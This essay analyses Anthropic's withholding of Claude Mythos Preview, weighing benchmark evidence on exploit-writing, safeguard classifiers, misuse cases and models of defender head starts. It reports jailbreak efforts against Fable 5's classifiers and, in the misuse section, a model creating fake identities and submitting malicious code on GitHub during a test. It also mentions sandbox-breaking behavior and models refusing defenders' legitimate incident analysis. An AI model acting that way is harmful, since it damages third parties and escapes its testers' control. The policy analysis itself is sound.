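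The slogan is misleading in other ways too. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, though no rule required it to, and dozens of organizations were already using it. The company believed that the people who maintain software should use a very good tool for attacking that software before the public gets access. It did not withhold the model over biological weapons, and it expected the risk from new ones to stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even if everyone had access.

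### What Anthropic knew in April

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw to do something the program should not allow. Many vulnerabilities only let someone crash the program. An attacker usually wants to run their own code on the victim's machine, which tends to require a more elaborate exploit and sometimes several flaws combined. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building such exploits worried Anthropic most.

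The company's main evidence was a comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked both models to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' programs. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws in a newer version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, the models tried to break about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst failure each attempt caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the highest step, complete control of the program, on ten up-to-date programs.

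Anthropic also had some evidence about unskilled users. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and by morning they had a complete exploit. GPT-2 had few malicious users partly because running it took expertise, so this evidence mattered for judging how widely people might misuse Mythos Preview. But this is only an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how often such requests failed.

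Outsiders could not check most of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from its private write-ups. Once it releases a write-up, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April and hasn't changed it since, but the hash can't show how serious the flaw is.

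The claim that the model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic first sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the remaining reports may have been less reliable.

Existing public benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's skill at exploitation, but academic researchers published two harder ones within weeks. ExploitBench uses 41 fixed flaws in V8, the engine Chrome uses to run code on web pages. ExploitGym uses 898 fixed flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software, and gives a model two hours for each.

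| Test | What counts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects | Programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws used to run the attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Flaws used to run the attacker's code, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The new benchmarks confirmed that the jump was large. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench checked its results and records. Some real targets would be harder to attack than those in ExploitGym, because its main setting switches off common defenses. Both benchmarks also gave the models a description of each flaw or the patch that repaired it, so neither measures the ability to find flaws. Criminals often have that information too, since they can study a published patch and attack people who have not installed it.

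The gap was smaller in a test on smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital money. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model.

So Anthropic had positive evidence of danger when it made its decision, and later tests confirmed the most important part. It had much less evidence about how the ability would lead to harm. A criminal with an exploit still has to choose a victim, avoid detection and profit from the break-in, and none of these experiments measured whether the model helped with these steps.

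### Simulated break-ins

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to testing a whole attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model first attempted separate puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little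 evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

The networks were easier targets than most companies would be. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Plenty of small organizations have poor security, so there are still many possible victims.

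AISI later received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second network in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If two models were equally good and each succeeded about half the time, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the second network, which no other model had completed, is better evidence that it was ahead.

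AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts take. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It also could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

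### Eight small models and one famous flaw

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Its researcher Stanislav Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that all eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

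The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one model described the flaw fully, another described it partially, and one called the code secure.

Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by picking out the relevant function from the thousands in a large program. Each model saw that function, along with some explanation of what it did. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to what Mythos Preview had done. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the complete files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw.

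A critic on X also pointed out that one of the small models reported a vulnerability even in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. On 9 April, Fort added a test of this to the article, in which each model ran three times on the vulnerable code and three times on the repaired code. All six models in the results table found the flaw in every run on the vulnerable code. But they raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model got every run right.

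False alarms matter because almost all code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags a third of the others produces 3,330 false alarms, or 333 for every real flaw. The rate may be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like broken code than a freshly repaired function does. Someone still has to check the alarms, and a model that can write a working exploit can do much of the checking itself.

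Fort accepted most of these limits, describing Anthropic's results as real and stating that the article had not shown that small models can find and exploit such flaws by themselves. Fort claimed that finding flaws depends less on the model than on the system around it, which narrows the search and filters the results. AISLE had used such a system since mid-2025 to find more than 180 vulnerabilities that software maintainers or others had confirmed. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but its record supports it. That record weakens any claim that defenders needed Mythos Preview to start finding serious flaws, but it barely affects Anthropic's claim about exploits.

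### One minor flaw in curl

One test on complete, real software used curl, an open-source program that transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never got access. Instead, someone who already had access scanned curl with the model and sent the project a report in early May.

Stenberg describes the result in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security problems, few of them false alarms. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes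 for perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools did.

Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had an advantage because they had searched the code first and found the easier flaws. Even a perfect tool would have reported no serious flaws if curl had none left, but within weeks the project had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, only one of which came from the Mythos report. AISLE says it found six more after curl had repaired the one from Mythos Preview. One scan therefore missed several flaws that people with other tools could find. Repeated scans might have found more. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a cost of nearly $20,000.

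The curl result is good evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview could find everything earlier tools missed. It isn't evidence about the model's ability to write exploits, because nobody asked it to attack curl. It also can't show what the model would find in software that nobody had scanned before, and most of the world's software is less well tested than curl.

### Why both sides had evidence

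Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into a single score and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

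Much of the public argument confused finding flaws with exploiting them. Stenberg and Fort mainly had evidence about finding flaws, while Anthropic's strongest numbers were about exploiting them, so these results are compatible. The distinction also matters for the decision to withhold the model, because defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, whereas attackers need exploits. If Mythos Preview's main advantage was in exploits, withholding it denied more to attackers than to defenders, who had other good tools for finding flaws.

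People were also discussing different versions of the model. Some testers had received an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners got a stronger one in April. Critics cited the early results to argue that Anthropic had withheld a model no better than one on public sale. They described those results correctly but were wrong about the withheld model, which was the stronger version. Several older benchmarks made this mistake easier to make, because both models scored near the maximum on them and so looked almost equal.

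Another problem with the evidence about discovery is that it doesn't separate the model's ability from the effort spent searching. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 large organizations. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but the organizations had also started searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits. If they spent ten times as much as before and found 3.6 times as many flaws, they were finding fewer per dollar. Nobody has published the spending figures that would settle this, so Epoch AI left open how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

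### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic describes it as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". The same day, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

Like Claude Opus 4, Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate models that monitor each conversation. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The same happens if they detect signs of distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to trigger too readily. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though the rate would be far higher for a security researcher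 or biologist.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of forbidden tasks. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent them completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

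Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards without reaching the abilities that had made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

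*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier refusals were avoidable and resulted from imprecise classifiers.

### Did the delay work, or was the alarm excessive?

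Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version within three months. A critic could reasonably ask how a model that was too risky in April could be safe in June.

The release of Fable 5 did not give the public the abilities that had worried Anthropic (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks when the classifiers were active. An ordinary customer who wanted a Mythos-level exploit was hardly better off in June than in April. When Anthropic created three levels of access for security professionals in October, they still had to apply. The release of Fable 5 therefore can't show that an unrestricted release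 of Mythos Preview in April would have been harmless.

Some evidence suggests that the delay was useful. Anthropic had said in April that a wider release depended on better safeguards. Opus 4.6 had nothing that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, so the company had to build most of these safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The outside tests suggest that the safeguards were hard to evade.

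A better objection is that Anthropic could have released a filtered model sooner. Fable 5's classifiers were crude, diverting even harmless questions about security, and Anthropic had run narrower classifiers for biological weapons since 2025. A filter that blocks an entire subject doesn't need to tell defenders from attackers, but it must withstand determined attempts to disguise a request, and making it that robust may well have taken the time. Only Anthropic knows when a crude but robust filter could have been ready. If it could have been ready in early May, the last month of the delay deprived the public of a much better model for programming and scientific research while adding little safety.

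The evidence favors the explanation that the delay was useful, at least in giving Anthropic time to build safeguards. Whether it also gave defenders enough time to repair their software depends on how the Glasswing partners used the delay. The alarm was excessive in one respect, because many people came away believing that only Mythos Preview could find serious flaws, when several existing tools already could. The April warning about exploits was sound, though Anthropic should have said how much harm it expected.

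### Misuse since April

Criminals wanted this kind of help. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) reported in September that attackers had used Claude to scout targets, exploit flaws and steal data. The cases came from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse case in the report that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model was one of distillation.

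Both sides can use this finding. It confirms that attackers will use a capable model if they can get one, so the people Anthropic worried about do exist. It also shows that attackers could already do damage with commercially available models, so an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have been responsible only for the harm it added. No published study has measured that added harm.

As with GPT-2, the lack of cases involving the strongest models is weak evidence that they were safe, because the restrictions may have prevented harm. Anthropic's report is also incomplete, since it presents selected cases that the company itself detected.

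The restrictions failed once, soon after the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group found the model partly by guessing its location. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but the behavior of people who break in out of curiosity is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same access.

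The clearest harm came from a model's own actions during an authorized test. In July, AISI was evaluating Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behavior severe. The company had warned in April that Mythos Preview occasionally took reckless actions, but its case for restricting access was mainly about malicious users. Withholding Mythos 5 from the public could not have prevented this incident, because the tester was the kind of organization Anthropic had chosen to trust.

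## Rivals, substitutes and defenders: whom withholding delays

Zhang, following Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), defines a model's marginal risk as the degree to which it increases risks beyond what is already within reach. For an unrestricted Mythos Preview, this is the harm it would have added to what attackers could already do. A model that writes excellent exploits has a high marginal risk unless criminals can download an equally good one.

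OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well, so anyone could already download most of that ability. According to Zhang, OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

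Small marginal risks can add up. If five developers in turn publish models that are each 10% more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the danger has grown by 61%. People also have to agree on what counts as already available, and a developer considering a delay has to guess what will become available before the delay ends.

### How far behind open models are

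Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to get, and nobody monitors how people use them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open models could do what the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short hacking tasks, but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in simulated break-ins. A long break-in attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

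In July, AISI could not say whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in Z.ai's comparison, the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model.

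Anthropic's researchers treated this as the end of the head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its claim may be a little too strong. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that puts it level with the best closed models from the beginning of the year, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can, but it may not do so as well.

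A closer match followed in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks and found that they performed comparably, even though Moonshot had removed security material from Kimi's training.

The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months since January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. A developer that withholds a leading model for six months should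 still expect a public substitute around the time the delay ends.

### A rival in the running example

The two-period example assumed that nobody else would release the dangerous capability. Let *q* now be the probability that a rival makes it public in the second period. If the capability is dangerous, the 100 units of harm then happen whatever the first developer has learned by waiting. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 × *q*, so waiting is worth

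2.85 − 5*q*.

Immediate release is still worth 1, so waiting is worse once *q* exceeds 0.37. (The formula leaves out the benefit people would get from the rival's dangerous model, but counting it would move the break-even point only to 0.38.) Open models are about half a year behind, so *q* could easily exceed 0.37 for any ability that rivals are trying to build.

The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to prepare. If their preparations avert a share *d* of the harm from the rival's release, waiting is worth

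2.85 − 5*q*(1 − *d*).

| Chance that a rival publishes | No preparation | Defenders avert 30% | Defenders avert 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.10 | 1.85 |
| 80% | −1.15 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 100% | −2.15 | −0.65 | 0.85 |

Any value above 1 favors waiting. Withholding can still be justified when a rival is certain to publish, but defenders then have to avert at least 63% of the harm. In the general condition for waiting, *p* × *a* × *H* > *C*, the share of harm averted is now *a* = 1 − *q*(1 − *d*).

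"Somebody else will publish it anyway" is also a convenient excuse, and acting on it can make it true. Two developers who each put the other's chance of publishing at 50% would both release at once if they expected no preparation, making the real probability 100%. Rivals sometimes show restraint. Z.ai waited two weeks and Moonshot cut back its model's hacking ability, so a developer shouldn't treat *q* as fixed.

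### Three groups with different substitutes

People differ greatly in how easily they can find a substitute for a withheld model. Daniel Commey models this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* using three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organized criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software, often with few resources. Opportunistic attackers make little effort and use whatever is easy to get.

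The first two groups each find an adequate substitute at a random time. If a group's rate is λ per year, its chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and its average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Suppose rivals' releases give everyone a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, and theft gives sophisticated attackers one at 0.25 a year. The attackers' total rate is then 0.95, so they wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders wait 1.43. The totals of 0.95 and 0.70 are Commey's illustrative assumptions, and the split between routes is invented for this example.

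Immediate release raises every group's chance of having the capability to 100%. Compared with restriction, it therefore raises a group's chance by exp(−λ*t*). After one year, the increase is 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers and 50 for defenders. Restriction favors the group that finds substitutes faster, because release would add less to that group's chance.

Those figures assume that the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. If it is more than about 1.3 times as useful to attackers, releasing it helps them more than it helps defenders, even though attackers would get substitutes sooner. Mythos Preview might well exceed that ratio because it is particularly good at writing exploits.

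Opportunistic attackers can make release do more harm than good even when defenders gain more from it than sophisticated attackers do. Opportunists have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as harm in a sophisticated attacker's. Defenders gain 0.50 and sophisticated attackers gain 0.39, so release has a net benefit of 0.11 before counting opportunists. Opportunists gain about 1, which cancels that benefit if they do about a ninth as much harm with the capability as sophisticated attackers would. Amateurs probably fell below that level with GPT-2, but they are a much more serious concern with Mythos Preview, which even untrained engineers could use to get an exploit.

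Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access rose from 2.5% in the cases with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in those with the most. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, lowering that share from 25.3% to 12.9%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. When Commey widened those ranges, the share for controlled access rose from 7.7% to 32.3%.

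The good result for open weights with safeguards depends on those safeguards deterring casual users. In Commey's main scenario, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. For a model like GLM-5.3, 62% therefore looks optimistic, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since some opportunists won't try any technique.

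Restrictions can also slow defenders down in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The company's staff wanted to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them. Smaller organizations may not be able to run a suitable model themselves, since Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3.

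### How long a head start should last

Security researchers gave defenders head starts long before AI models could find flaws. OpenAI compared its handling of GPT-2 to coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer of a flaw tells only the vendor until a deadline passes. In *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled a coordinator who sets the deadline and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. In their model, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, *The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026).

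Coordinated disclosure works if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor patches it before they discover it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an exploit. Models that find flaws and write exploits cheaply make all three conditions harder to meet. They also make it natural to extend the idea from withholding details of a flaw to withholding the model that could find it.

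In Commey's version, the developer gives selected defenders the model first and releases it publicly after τ years. Defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, and attackers find a substitute at a rate λ. The chance that a typical defender finishes before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)].

Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, which means a defender takes just under five months on average. With λ at 0.95 and a window of six months, the first part is 2.5 / 3.45 = 0.72 and the second is 1 − exp(−1.725) = 0.82, so the chance of success is about 60%. The table adds a case with slower defenders, who take an average of two years, and one with faster attackers, who find a substitute in an average of five months.

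| Length of the window | Commey's rates | Slower defenders | Faster attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| Three months | 42% | 10% | 36% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% | 47% |
| One year | 70% | 26% | 51% |
| No end date | 72% | 34% | 51% |

Under any of these assumptions, Z.ai's two-week window was far too short for most defenders. But extending a window beyond six months adds little, and no extension can make up for slow defenders. A developer will usually achieve more by doubling the speed of repairs than by doubling the delay. The formula somewhat overstates the protection because it ignores faulty repairs and leaks from the selected group. An unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview almost immediately.

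### Why the gap matters more than the level

Landolt and colleagues modelled the same decision as a game played in weekly rounds. A laboratory first decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it. Each side's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on the model it has.

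With the success rates that Landolt and colleagues used, the average times for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's route through the patch, are:

| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit | Defender's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

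A better model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but giving it to both doubles the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Withholding it from everyone leaves the attacker ahead, so a total embargo is a poor way to protect software.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, losses fell to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share. For Mythos Preview, they calculate that the best head start for the defender would be 24 weeks.

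That number is much less reliable than the general result. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results. They then varied the rates according to how much the five disagreed, and a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials. But five roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the true uncertainty may be much larger.

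The length of the head start also depends on how much the laboratory loses by delaying, which Landolt and colleagues could not estimate. They picked a value from the range in which the best delay is neither zero nor as long as possible. At that value, the best window for one flaw instead of two was 12 weeks. Their game also has no rivals, so attackers stay one generation behind for as long as the laboratory withholds its model. But Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which would have narrowed the gap before the 24 weeks were over.

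### From a flaw on a list to a protected user

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, made good use of its early access. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A previous search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. The model was only part of the reason for the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company had also become much better at steering models and filtering their results. Mozilla also had the advantage of controlling the code, the testing and the updates, so it could take a flaw from discovery to repair.

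Even Mozilla's users are exposed for a time, because Firefox's source code is public and attackers can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given such fixes, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

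Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. This protects them less when a model can work out an attack from the fix itself. Anthropic found the same problem with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without source code. Users used to have time to update because few experts could do this work. Since attackers can use any patch to locate the flaw it fixes, a head start in finding flaws can therefore harm people who don't install the repairs.

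Project Glasswing as a whole has found far more vulnerabilities than it has visibly fixed. Fasano and colleagues credit its partners with finding more than 10,000 in important software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix.

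The true share of repairs is probably higher. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 in the ledger, so the ledger must leave out much of what partners repaired in their own software. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But the undercount would have to be very large for the repair record to look good. If the reports had waited three months on average, a repaired share of 4% would mean a repair rate of about 0.17 a year, compared with 2.5 in Commey's example. At that rate, a six-month window would protect about 7% of the flaws in time instead of 60%.

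Maintainers are short of people to check reports and write patches, and finding flaws faster makes their backlog longer. The US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July to verify AI-found flaws, rank them and send them to the right defenders. Commey points out that the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws are repaired.

### The PHP emergency

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and reported two critical flaws. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Website owners had to rush to install them because word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access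 to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts.

Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. So the defenders seem to have done well in the first few days, despite losing part of their head start. Enormous publicity helped by leading owners to treat the update as urgent, a response that the maintainer of an obscure program can't count on.

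Anthropic could not have kept the PHP flaws hidden by withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public, because two other companies' models were good enough to help find them.

The PHP emergency was one of several that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert sees the reported strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now patching. That may be right, but each emergency takes the same specialists away from other repairs, and Lambert expects the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

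### When a head start is wasted

A head start doesn't help protect software whose maintainers are outside the selected group and don't hear from anyone in it. In the running example, if the chance that a rival publishes is 80%, defenders have to avert about 54% of the harm to make waiting worthwhile. If the selected defenders fix 60% of the flaws in their software in time and look after half of the exposed software, they avert roughly 30% of the harm, and the developer should have released immediately. If they look after nine tenths of it, they avert 54%, which is just enough.

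Defenders also waste time if they spend it only on finding flaws. Users remain as exposed as before until someone repairs the flaw, and they may be worse off if nobody installs the repair. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to tested patches and protected systems. The share of users running repaired software would be a much better measure of success than the number of vulnerabilities found, which Anthropic has publicized most.

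Anthropic's delay changed who had the capability, at least for a few months. Opportunistic attackers had no comparable open model until Z.ai published GLM-5.3, though some sophisticated attackers may have had private substitutes sooner. Mozilla used the time well, but many other maintainers apparently did not manage to. By late summer, the argument for withholding the model from these maintainers was much weaker because attackers could download something similar.

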